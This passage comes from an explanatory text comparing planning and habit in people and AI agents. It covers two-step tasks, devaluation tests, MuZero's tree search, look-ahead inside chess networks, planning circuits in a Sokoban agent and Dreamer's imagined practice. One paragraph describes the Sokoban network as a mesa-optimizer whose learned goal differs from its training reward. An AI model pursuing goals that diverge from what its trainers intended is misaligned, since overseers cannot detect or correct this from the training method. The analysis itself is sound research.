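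They also simulated planners with muddled models. One learned at a rate of 0.8 after likely transitions and 0.2 after unlikely ones, as a person might if they regarded the unlikely ones as flukes. In the earlier example, A then leads B by 0.16 after a reward at X by the likely route, and B leads A by 0.04 after a reward at Y by the unlikely route. The accurate planner's leads are 0.10 each way and cancel out, but averaged over the two routes, the muddled planner is more likely to repeat A after a reward, which researchers take as the sign of model-free control. The standard analysis therefore classified this planner, which only ever planned, as a mixture of model-based and model-free control.

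Researchers still disagree about how much of the human data comes from misunderstanding the task. Castro Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) found that people who received no explanation of the task began with model-free choices and became much more model-based once someone explained its structure. But when another team gave the carpet story to 59 people, they still showed a mixture of model-free and model-based choices, even after the team excluded those who had failed questions about the instructions. So confusion can produce the model-free pattern, but it probably does not account for all of it. The same doubt applies to any artificial agent that gets the task as a written description, including the language models that researchers have begun to test. A model that misreads the description may plan and still look habitual.

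### The habits that would not form

It is unclear how well devaluation detects habits in people. If practice turns goal-directed actions into habits, longer training should make people less sensitive to devaluation. By 2018, only one published experiment had shown this effect. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) reported five attempts to show it, none of which found the effect.

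In one experiment, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to the wrists. Some practised each response twice and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74%, against 2% for the other wrist, and extra practice did not significantly change this gap. Practice also had no clear effect in a version with unpleasant noises and up to 96 practice trials per signal, or in a task in which 43 people earned pictures of coins, some of which then lost their value.

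The remaining two experiments repeated the one published experiment that had succeeded, in which people pressed buttons for snacks and then ate one of the snacks until they wanted no more. In the second, people who trained for three days pressed 11,407 times on average, and people who trained for one day pressed 2,105 times. Both groups then cut back equally on presses for the unwanted snack.

In every experiment, some people kept responding for outcomes they no longer wanted. De Wit and colleagues, like Balleine and Dezfouli, warn that such persistence need not be habit. They apply this warning to obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which patients often keep responding after an outcome is devalued. In one study, the patients' failures correlated with their knowledge of which response earned which outcome, but not with how well they knew which response to make. This suggests poor goal-directed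 control more than excessive habit.

The two tests also agree only in part. De Wit and colleagues cite studies in which people with higher model-based scores on the two-step task were more sensitive to devaluation, while model-free scores were unrelated to this sensitivity. These findings support using either test to detect goal-directed control, but not calling someone habitual because of a high model-free score.

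The failures don't show that people lack habits, because laboratory training may be too short. In a diary study that de Wit and colleagues mention, a new habit took an average of 66 days to form. Researchers have since had some success inducing habits. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that longer training with a phone app reduced sensitivity to devaluation, though model-free learning in that study was associated with goal-directed behaviour. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes a task that produces inflexible responses within about an hour, but its results haven't yet been compared with those of other habit tests.

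Researchers who study artificial agents have one advantage over those who study people. They can save copies of an agent at different stages of training and give every copy the same test, without the differences in mood, memory or understanding found between human participants. Even so, they should classify a response as a habit only when there is positive evidence, such as the response strengthening with repetition and following its cue whatever the outcome.

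### Looking inside, and counting steps

In all these cases, different mechanisms could produce the same behaviour, so it helps to look at the mechanism. A *probe* is a simple program that researchers train to read some quantity from a network's internal activity, such as the square to which an agent will push a box ten moves later. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains information about the future, but this is still weak evidence of a plan. Anyone who sees the commuter turn left out of her office can predict that she will reach the station, even if she is walking there from habit. The probe has to do better than one that reads only the current position, or the information may add nothing to what the situation already determines.

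A probe can also pick up the wrong quantity. If X has usually been the rewarding state, activity that seems to represent an expectation of reaching X may represent only an expectation of reward. The two-step task with reversing transitions helps with this too, because expected states and expected rewards can vary separately in it.

Researchers can go further with an *intervention*, changing the activity so that it represents a different route and checking whether the agent takes that route. If it does, the representation helps to control the action. If the agent moves aimlessly instead, the intervention has probably damaged something else. A memorised sequence of moves can also be read from the activity in advance and steer behaviour, so a successful intervention does not show that the agent chose its plan for the sake of the outcome. To show that, researchers need to combine this evidence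 with a change test and see whether the internal plan changes when the goal loses its value.

The last criterion, extra sequential computation, bears most directly on deliberative control. It requires that more computation improve the result, and that later steps work on the results of earlier ones and be able to overturn them. A system can meet the first requirement without deliberating. Roitman considers how many times one would have to ask a language model whether an email is spam to estimate its probability of answering "yes". In the worst case, it takes 97 runs to get within 0.10 of the true figure with 95% confidence, and 9,604 runs to get within 0.01. The estimate improves steadily with more runs, but no run uses the result of another, so repeated sampling fails the second requirement. A single forward pass leaves limited room for later steps to revise earlier ones, because a network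 has a fixed number of layers.

The final choice must also depend on the steps. The people who explained their card choices by logic gave a sequence of reasons that had not produced those choices. The same could be true of a language model's written reasoning, however long it is. Researchers can test for dependence by cutting the reasoning short, altering a step, or deleting the steps, and then checking whether the final choice changes.

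Experimenters often have to infer a person's steps from response times, which is risky. The light drinkers in the study by Musial and colleagues took about 529 milliseconds to choose after a change of transitions, and 576 to 596 after changes of reward. The researchers treat this as evidence against planning, since a planner should need time to work through the altered routes. But they also suggest that the options differed more clearly in value in the transition condition, which alone could have made people quicker. In an artificial system, researchers can count the steps and stop the computation after any one of them to see what the system would have chosen.

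## Game players that combine a policy network with tree search

Programs that play Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through future positions suit this kind of test well, because a researcher can count the search's simulations or switch the search off. The comparison with intuition and deliberation also looks most natural here, since the network evaluates a position in a single pass and the search explores where possible moves lead. Google DeepMind built the best-known examples. AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go by playing against itself, AlphaZero (2017) extended the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi, and MuZero (2019) learned to play without being given the rules.

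### How the search chooses a move

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a network that takes in a board position and, in one forward pass, outputs a probability for each move, called its *prior*, and an estimate of the result for the player to move, called the *value*. The value ranges from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

The program could just play the move with the highest prior. Instead it runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible continuations one simulation at a time. In each simulation, the program does four things:

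1. It selects a path from the current position, always following the move with the highest score, until it reaches a position that it has not yet examined.
2. It expands the tree by adding that position.
3. It evaluates the position by running the network on it once, which gives a value and a set of priors for the next moves.
4. It backs up the result, adding one visit to every move on the path and updating the average value found beyond each move.

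The score that guides selection is

score(s,a) = Q(s,a) + c P(s,a) √ΣN(s,b) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average value the search has found so far after move a in position s. Unlike the Q of Q-learning, it is stored in the search tree and starts at 0. P(s,a) is the prior, N(s,a) is the number of visits to the move, ΣN(s,b) is the total number of visits to all moves in that position, and c sets how much the search explores. The second term favours moves with a high prior and few visits, so early simulations follow the network's suggestions and later ones depend more on what the search has found.

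Suppose there are two moves, A with a prior of 0.8 and B with a prior of 0.2, and c is 1. All values are from the point of view of the player choosing. Both scores start at 0, and we break the tie in favor of the move with the higher prior.

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Move followed | Value found | New average for that move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | A | −0.6 | −0.2 |
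| 3 | 0.18 | 0.28 | B | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.57 | B | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.48 | B | 0.4 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.48 | B | 0.3 | 0.35 |

The network favours A, and the first simulation rates the position after A as mildly good, at 0.2. The second simulation goes one move deeper and finds a strong reply for the opponent, which lowers A's average value to (0.2 − 0.6)/2 = −0.2. After six simulations B has four visits and A has two, so the program plays B, the most visited move. A seventh simulation would return to A because its high prior keeps its selection score slightly above B's, at 0.453 to 0.448.

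The tree search is decision-time planning and also fits the definition of deliberative control. It compares alternatives, later simulations build on earlier ones, and the final choice can differ from the move the policy network ranked highest. The search covers only a tiny part of the tree because the network's priors steer it away from most moves. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero evaluated about 80,000 chess positions per second, while its opponent Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, evaluated 70 million.

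Silver and colleagues also tested the network without search. In a tournament with five seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of 5,185, while its network alone, always playing the move with the highest prior probability, reached 3,055. A 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, so with a lead of 2,130 points, the full program would almost never lose to the network alone. Still, the network came close to the 3,144 rating of AlphaGo Fan, which had used search to beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015.

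### Planning with a learned model

AlphaGo Zero's search uses the rules of Go to work out which position each move produces. MuZero uses a learned world model instead, as described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019). One part of the network turns what the program observes, such as a board or a video-game screen, into an internal state. A second part takes an internal state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next internal state. A third produces priors and a value from any internal state, so the search can run much as it does in AlphaGo Zero. The network is trained only to predict rewards, values and priors accurately, so its internal states don't have to match real board positions.

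MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It depended on search more in some games than in others. In Go, searches of up to ten seconds per move worked as well with the learned model as with the true rules, although training had used searches of about a tenth of a second. In Atari games, more search helped only a little, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations. MuZero played these games well even with a single simulation, which amounts to choosing directly from the policy network. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the network had internalised the benefits of search.

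The Atari player's final choices therefore hardly depend on its world model and search procedure, but both mattered during training. A comparable network trained on Ms. Pac-Man by Q-learning, without search, learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

A search procedure also does not guarantee that a player will respond when an outcome changes in value. Suppose a Go tournament counts wins by more than ten points as losses. An engineer could add this rule to AlphaGo Zero's search without retraining the network, and any simulation that reached the end of a game would then be scored correctly. But most simulations in the opening stop much earlier, at positions that the network still evaluates by the old rule. The program would probably adapt near the end of the game and hardly at all at the beginning.

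MuZero would do worse, because its model has learned to predict the old rewards and there is no rulebook to edit. With its weights frozen, it would still plan towards an outcome that no longer counted, so it would fail a devaluation test despite planning at decision time on every move.

### Turning search results into intuition

AlphaGo Zero's network learns from its own searches. For every position in a game against itself, the program stores the share of visits that each move received, π, and the eventual result, z. Training then adjusts the network's priors p and value v to reduce

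(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the value towards the actual result, and the second pulls the priors towards the visit shares. In the example above, the priors of 0.8 and 0.2 would move towards 0.33 and 0.67. In similar positions the network would then be more likely to suggest B immediately, which would give the next search a better start.

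*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) had proposed the same cycle a few months earlier and named it *expert iteration*. A tree search is the expert, and a network is the apprentice that imitates it. Anthony and colleagues compared the network to System 1 and the search to System 2. In their account, a human player uses intuition to pick out promising lines to analyse, and repeated analysis gradually improves that intuition.

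Their results with the board game Hex show that the search can train the network and the network can improve the search. After learning from about 400,000 positions that the search had analysed, the network alone won 87 of 162 games against that search, which used 10,000 simulations per move. The search guided by the network beat the unguided search in 97% of games. By comparison, doubling the number of simulations in the unguided search gave it a win rate of only 56% against the original.

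*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains why the search and the network complement each other. The search finds strong actions for one position but learns nothing that carries over to others, while the network is good at generalizing across positions. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the cycle to language models.

Anthony and colleagues describe System 2 as conscious, rule-based and unique to humans, but their results with expert iteration in Hex don't depend on any of these properties. The comparison works because, in both human thinking and expert iteration, a slow process improves on the suggestions of a fast one, which then learns from the improvements.

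Training the policy network to match the search's move probabilities resembles habit formation, but it fits Miller's account better than the model-free one. In Miller's account, habits copy the goal-directed controller's choices without using reward. Similarly, the second term of the training formula contains these probabilities but not the result of the game. The value output, by contrast, is trained on who won, so it is closer to a model-free store of expected reward.

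But the network never replaces the search. A heavily trained rat may stop taking the value of its food into account, whereas AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move throughout its training games, however familiar the position. The network suggests moves and the search evaluates them, which is closer to the two-stage account of Balleine and Dezfouli than to the proposal by Daw and colleagues, in which two controllers compete for control. The network also differs from a habit, which is tied to a familiar cue, because it must choose moves in positions that were not in its training data.

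### Chess without explicit search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested how well a network could play chess without any search when choosing a move. They took the positions from 10 million human games and had the chess engine Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. They then trained transformers, the type of network used in most language models, to predict these estimates. The largest had 270 million parameters.

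To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning. Although a planner supplied these action values during training, the program only compares the stored values when it plays and never generates the position that a move leads to.

The comparison below includes Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero. The ratings come from a tournament among the programs, and the puzzles are 10,000 positions that require an exact sequence of moves.

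| Player | Search at the moment of choice | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's policy network | None | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela's policy network | None | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela | 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Transformer of Ruoss and colleagues | None | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16 | 50 milliseconds per move | 2,711 | 99.8% |

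Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the transformer's training data, so it can't have memorised most of the answers. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, but only 2,299 against other programs there. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap: people tend to resign lost games, programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely, and the two groups' ratings may not be comparable.

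The transformer had a weakness in positions that it was winning easily. Its training data gave every forced checkmate a 100% chance of winning, however many moves away it was. The program might therefore pass up a checkmate in three moves for one in five, then switch to another plan on the next turn, since it had no record of its earlier moves. Sometimes it failed to finish the game. For play on Lichess, the researchers added a rule that if the top five moves all seemed almost certain to win and Stockfish agreed, the program played Stockfish's choice. The grandmaster rating therefore includes a little help from a search engine. One would expect this weakness in a chooser with stored values, because the value of a won position doesn't have to include the moves that win it.

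### Look-ahead inside the network

A program that runs no search may still look ahead inside a forward pass. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for this in Leela's policy network, a 15-layer transformer with separate internal activity for each of the 64 squares. They used 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version did not, because these were most likely to require look-ahead. The best line in each includes at least the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up.

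In their first experiment, they ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board, then copied the activity for one square from the altered run into the original one. In layer 10, copying the activity for the square where the follow-up move would land had an average effect large enough to cut the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. No other square mattered nearly as much, except the altered square and the square of the first move.

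They also found a connection that often carries information from the square of the follow-up move to the square of the first move. It is one of about 1.5 million such connections, and in more than 10% of puzzles, deleting it had an effect large enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18% or less. A probe predicted the follow-up move with 92% accuracy, while similar probes reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, which also receives the current position.

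Leela's network learned from an earlier version that planned using search. But it was trained to match only the search's final move preferences and the results of games, so it had to develop its own way of reaching similar choices. Jenner and colleagues make no claim about quieter positions, where simple rules of thumb may be enough. They also followed only one line of play per puzzle, so their results don't show whether the network compares several.

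Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined both the depth of the look-ahead and the comparison. Counting each player's turn as a separate move, he found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's own third and fourth. The signal weakened for later moves, and the probe's accuracy at the seventh move was low, though still better than on a random network.

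To test whether the network compares lines of play, Cruz used 609 puzzles in which it had no clear preference between two good first moves. Disrupting the activity that represents the follow-up move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. This suggests that its choice depends on the later consequences of both moves. However, the results varied heavily with the type of position. Some components mattered more when checkmate was near, and others when it was not. Cruz concludes that he can't tell true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

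Even when the look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's network would choose if its computation ended at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. The look-ahead still appeared to be working, since the follow-up move influenced the network's preferences and a probe could identify it with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

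Sandmann and colleagues attribute the errors to a learned preference for safe play that grows stronger in the late layers. When they altered layer 13's activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. With the same change, on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more but got 129 wrong that it had previously solved. The preference is probably sensible in ordinary games, where most sacrifices lose.

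These puzzles reverse the order of default-interventionist theories, since a general preference overrides an answer that look-ahead had already found. Leela solves these puzzles when it has enough time for explicit search. In 97% of them, the network's value output was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move it chose, so trying both moves and comparing the values would have favoured the correct one.

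At least in difficult tactical positions, Leela's policy network is not purely reflexive, because a representation of a future move affects what it plays. Calling it the engine's "intuition" describes its role in the program but not how it works. We don't know whether the transformer built by Ruoss and colleagues also looks ahead, but Jenner and colleagues think it possible because the two networks are similar in design and strength.

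### Unusual positions

If a network relies on stored knowledge, unfamiliar positions should weaken its play more than they weaken a searching player's. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to copy Stockfish's preferred moves, using data from Ruoss and colleagues. Before training, they removed from the data every position that could arise only after a pawn had been promoted, such as one with three white queens.

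The network completely solved 54.7% of puzzles of the kind they had removed, close to its 58.8% on ordinary puzzles. On more extreme boards, with two to four white rooks and up to 15 white knights, it mostly followed the rules but judged moves poorly. Its moves were legal 90.2% of the time but matched Stockfish's first choice only 2% of the time.

Mészáros and colleagues then had the network play full games of Chess960, which keeps the rules of chess almost unchanged but shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. Its opponents were five weakened versions of Stockfish, from level 0 to level 4. In standard chess the network finished third of the six players, ahead of level 2. In Chess960 it fell to fifth, behind level 1. On Lichess, where it also faced people, its ratings in the two games were almost the same, at 1,550 and 1,571. The researchers suggest that neither people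 nor the network can rely on memorised openings in Chess960, whereas Stockfish searches for a move in the same way in both games. The Lichess comparison is less certain, because the researchers couldn't control who played against the network.

A third game, Horde, changes the goal as well as the position. White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. The network finished last, winning 31 of 250 games as White and 76 of 250 as Black. Ordinary Stockfish cannot play Horde because it searches for checkmate, so the researchers used a version with the rules of Horde built in. This gave the network's opponents an advantage, because the network's only information about the game was the unfamiliar board. Its wins as Black do not show that it had adopted the new goal, since capturing pieces is usually good in ordinary chess too. Testing this would require Horde positions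 in which the old and new goals favour different moves.

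## Two agents whose training method does not reveal how they choose

Leela's policy network and the transformer of Ruoss and colleagues both learned chess from programs that searched, so any look-ahead inside them could be an imitation of those programs. DRC, a network that solves the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, learned from reward alone, through model-free reinforcement learning, yet it forms plans and revises them before it moves. Dreamer, a family of agents that play video games and control simulated robots, learns a world model and trains its policy on experience that the model generates, but it normally acts by following the policy, without comparing possible futures. Classifying either agent by its training method would therefore misidentify how it chooses actions.

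### A puzzle that punishes haste

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small warehouse, drawn as a grid, and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and the level becomes unsolvable. A careless push may not matter until many moves later, so researchers often use the puzzle to study planning. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses levels on an 8-by-8 grid with four boxes, four targets and a different arrangement of walls each time.

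Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) in 2019. The version that Bush and colleagues studied has three layers, each with a memory laid out like the board, holding 32 numbers for every square. Small filters called *kernels* compute a square's new values from the old values of that square and its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times, which makes nine layers of computation in sequence. Each run through the three layers is called a *tick*. The memory carries over from one move to the next, and later ticks can build on earlier ones.

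This design has no world model or search procedure, and training only adjusted the weights to earn more reward. Even so, DRC agents outperform MuZero at Sokoban, and they solve more levels when they get extra ticks before their first move. That looks like planning, but learned rules can imitate a planner well, as the two-step task showed, so Bush and colleagues looked inside the network.

### Reading the plan and changing it

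They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. This definition does not require an explicit world model, as definitions of planning usually do, but the agent must still predict consequences in some way. Their test has three parts.

They first used two kinds of probe. For every square, one predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the other predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either could also predict that this would never happen. Each probe used only the 32 numbers for that square and had 160 weights, too few to solve the puzzle by itself. These probes did far better than others given only the board.

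Bush and colleagues next watched the plans form by combining the probes' answers for all the squares into a map of the routes the agent was going to take. This map changed from tick to tick, as routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time. In one level, the network started with an obvious route, which was blocked, and replaced it with a longer one. In another, it reassigned a box to a different target. These are selected examples, but the researchers also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The map predicted the agent's later moves increasingly well as the ticks went by.

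Finally, the researchers altered the agent's plans. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They then added the pattern for "never" to the memory at squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route after these changes. The ranges cover the results for the three layers, which they altered one at a time.

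| Which route they changed | Patterns from trained probes | Patterns from random probes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| The path of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

In the examples shown, the rest of the map also changed to fit the new route. The intervention had given the network a different plan to carry out, rather than changing only one step.

Bush and colleagues also checked when this ability appeared, using copies of the network saved every million steps during the first 50 million steps of training. The copies with more readable plans also gained more from extra time before moving.

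### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the algorithm behind such plans in another DRC network trained on Sokoban. Its memory consists of 96 *channels*, 32 in each layer, and each channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board. The researchers could read future moves without a probe in 59 of the channels, which they call *path channels*. For instance, a high value for a square in a "push right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it to the right. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones, which lets the network store a plan in which two boxes cross the same square at different times and in different directions.

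Kernels that respond to the picture of the board start a route by marking squares next to the boxes, the targets and the agent. Other kernels then extend the marks one square at a time. When the agent pushes a box right, the box moves one square right, so a forward kernel adds activity there. A backward kernel starts from the target and adds activity to the square the box must have come from. Separate, weaker kernels turn routes around corners, so routes tend to run straight for as long as they can.

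Walls and other obstacles add negative values to the path channels. The same kernels that extend a route also carry these values back along it, which erases the last few steps of a blocked route and allows another to form. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as a form of backtracking.

Suppose a target lies below and to the right of a box, with nothing in the way. Pushing the box down then right is just as good as pushing it right then down. In a level like this, both routes appeared in the path channels at first, with similar strength. But channels for different directions inhibit each other on the same square, so the slightly stronger route soon suppressed the other. When the researchers deleted the inhibitory connections, both routes stayed active.

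They also tested whether the network depends on what these channels store. At each step, they erased the values a channel had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The comparison is a little unfair because the first group is larger, but erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%, about four times the drop from the other 37.

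Path channels also gave better control over the agent than probes. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change the agent's next action. For the agent's own movements, changing the path channels worked in 53.2% of cases and using probes worked in 20.7%. For movements of boxes, the figures were 86.3% and 82.5%. They think the probes had also picked up channels that correlate with the plan but don't control anything. If so, a failed intervention with a probe is weak evidence that a network has no plan, since the probe may have found the wrong activity.

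Showing the network the first board ten times before it moves gives it more time to think and modestly improves its solve rate, by 4.7%. The network uses these extra ticks to continue working on the routes already in its memory, unlike a language model asked repeatedly about the same email.

DRC therefore plans at decision time. Its control is also deliberative, on a small scale, because it considers alternative routes, can give one up, and acts on the one that remains. It does this without words, and mostly within a few ticks.

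### Is that a world model?

Taufeeque and colleagues say only that they found "some components of a transition model". The extension kernels encode where a push will take a box, and the negative signals encode where it can't go. Together these cover a good part of Sokoban's rules. These components are also not a memory of particular levels, since the plans that Bush and colleagues decoded adapted when walls appeared or disappeared, and the network could plan in levels with extra boxes and targets. Taufeeque and colleagues also got a network trained on 10-by-10 boards (the same 8-by-8 area with a wall around it) to solve a 40-by-40 level by making the extension kernels 1.4 times as strong, so that longer routes would hold together.

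Still, no part of the network can predict what the board will look like after an arbitrary series of moves. The network predicts routes, using kernels that are useful only in a grid world with pushable objects. Its design also helps, because a memory shaped like the board, with the same weights at every square, suits a game whose rules are the same everywhere and depend only on neighbouring squares. Learning to plan might be much harder for a network without this design.

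Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in a DRC agent that plays a simplified Pac-Man, and in a Sokoban agent with a more ordinary image-processing network. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. DRC can fairly be described as having a partial world model for one kind of puzzle, intertwined with the procedure that uses it. This model is enough for decision-time planning in Sokoban, but it is not general enough for the agent to use on another task.

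A proper devaluation test would also be difficult to give DRC. The board shows where the targets are but not what they are worth, so a frozen network cannot detect that a box on a certain target no longer earns anything. Removing the target from the picture would be a different test, because the network would then receive an ordinary level with one fewer target.

The network's goal differs slightly from the reward it was trained on. Training deducts 0.1 points for each step, so a long route should be worth less than a short one, but the values in the path channels don't fall with length. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route connects box and target first and then suppresses the longer one. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make the network take the longer of two routes. They regard DRC as a *mesa-optimizer*, a term that Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced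 in 2019 for a trained system that pursues a goal of its own through internal reasoning. The difference is harmless in Sokoban, but it shows that model-free training can produce a planner whose goal differs slightly from the reward, and that nobody would learn this from the training method.

### Dreamer: practice in imagination

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third version of Dreamer. It has three neural networks: a world model, an *actor*, which is the policy, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow from a situation. They learn in a loop:

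1. The agent acts in the environment and stores what it observed, what it did and what reward it received.
2. The world model learns from these records. It compresses each observation into a compact internal state, and learns to predict the next state, the reward and whether the episode will continue.
3. Starting from recorded situations, the actor chooses actions and the world model predicts what follows, which produces imagined sequences up to a horizon of 16 steps.
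4. The critic learns to predict the return, meaning the total future reward, and the actor learns to favour actions that turned out better than the critic expected.

Suppose an imagined sequence brings a reward of 1 at its last step and none before that, and the critic expects a further 2 from the situation at the end. If we ignore discounting, the return is 3. If the critic had estimated 2.4 for the starting situation, then things went better than expected by

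3 − 2.4 = 0.6

and the actor becomes more likely to choose that first action in similar situations. In practice, Dreamer blends several estimates that switch from predicted rewards to the critic's judgement at different points in the sequence.

This is close to the prediction error in Q-learning. The main difference is that the agent learns from imagined experience, so it can practise far more than it acts. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, call this use of a model *background planning*, as opposed to decision-time planning. The classic example is Dyna, which improves its stored values between real actions.

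When Dreamer acts, it samples an action from the actor "without lookahead planning" (Hafner et al.). It still uses the world model to update the internal state that the actor reads, but the model only tracks the present, like the one in Russell and Norvig's model-based reflex agent.

If the rat pressing a lever for pellets were a Dreamer agent with frozen weights, it should keep pressing after the pellets lost their value, because it doesn't use that value when choosing an action. If training continued, the reward predictor might learn from pellets eaten elsewhere that they are now worthless, and imagined practice could then weaken the tendency to press before the agent touched the lever again.

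Training with or without a world model can go with either way of choosing, as these four agents show.

| | Chooses without explicit planning | Plans when it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Trains without a world model | Q-learning with a table of values | DRC |
| Trains with a world model | Dreamer | MuZero |

Dreamer's classification in this table is less certain than DRC's because it is based on the explicit parts of the program. DRC shows that a network can plan without any part labelled as a planner, so Dreamer's actor might also have learned some look-ahead. Testing this would take the kind of probes and interventions that Bush and colleagues used.

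### What imagined practice achieves

The third version of Dreamer handled more than 150 tasks with a single configuration and was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples. This is hard because the player must first gather materials and make a series of tools, and each game has a new world.

Dreamer 4 faced a different version of the problem because it could not play during training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) gave it only 2,541 hours of recorded human play, with the players' mouse and keyboard actions. This is closer to training a robot, where running a half-trained policy may be slow or dangerous.

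Training had three phases. First, a world model learned to predict the video, given the players' actions. The agent then learned to predict rewards and to imitate people in the parts of the recordings where they completed a relevant task. In the last phase, the policy trained inside the world model, with a penalty for straying too far from the imitation policy.

The researchers then ran 1,000 games of up to an hour each. Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. OpenAI's VPT, the earlier offline agent used for comparison, trained on about 100 times as much data but got sticks in 53% of games and hardly ever progressed further. Another agent, built by training the image-and-text model Gemma 3 to imitate the same players, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games.

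Imagined practice also made Dreamer 4 faster and more successful than its own imitation policy, and it helped most with the hardest items. Both policies use the same pretrained world model, so this comparison is better evidence for the value of imagined practice than the comparison with VPT.

Inside the model that the agent practised in, a human player could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 inside the best rival model tested. But its memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and objects in the inventory sometimes change for no reason.

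Finding a diamond in Minecraft takes an experienced player about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 did not have to plan this whole sequence, because the researchers had supplied the order of the steps. During the test, a fixed series of prompts specified which item to pursue next, and the policy carried out each step.

### Does planning help more in training or in use?

Dreamer does well without explicit planning when it acts, but that doesn't show whether planning would improve it. Hamrick and colleagues investigated this question with MuZero because its search can be switched on and off separately at three points. The search can supply the move preferences that the policy network learns to match, choose the actions from which the agent gathers experience, and choose actions in the final test.

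They tried the combinations on eight tasks, including Go on a small board, Sokoban, Atari games and controlling simulated bodies. On their scale, an untrained policy scores 0% and the full version of MuZero scores 100%.

| Where MuZero used its full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere; it looked one step ahead to compute what to learn | 46.7% |
| To compute what to learn | 68.5% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
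| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and to choose actions in the final test | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came during training. Once the policy had learned from searches and from the experience that searching produced, letting it search in the final test added less than ten points. Search during the test mattered a great deal only in Go and in Acrobot, a task in which the agent must swing a two-part pendulum upright.

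More search at test time did not help much either. The agents had trained with 10 to 50 simulations per move in most tasks, and overall they did slightly worse when they used 625 in the test. Errors in the learned model may have built up over the longer searches. But even when Hamrick and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true simulator, the median gain was only about 2 points.

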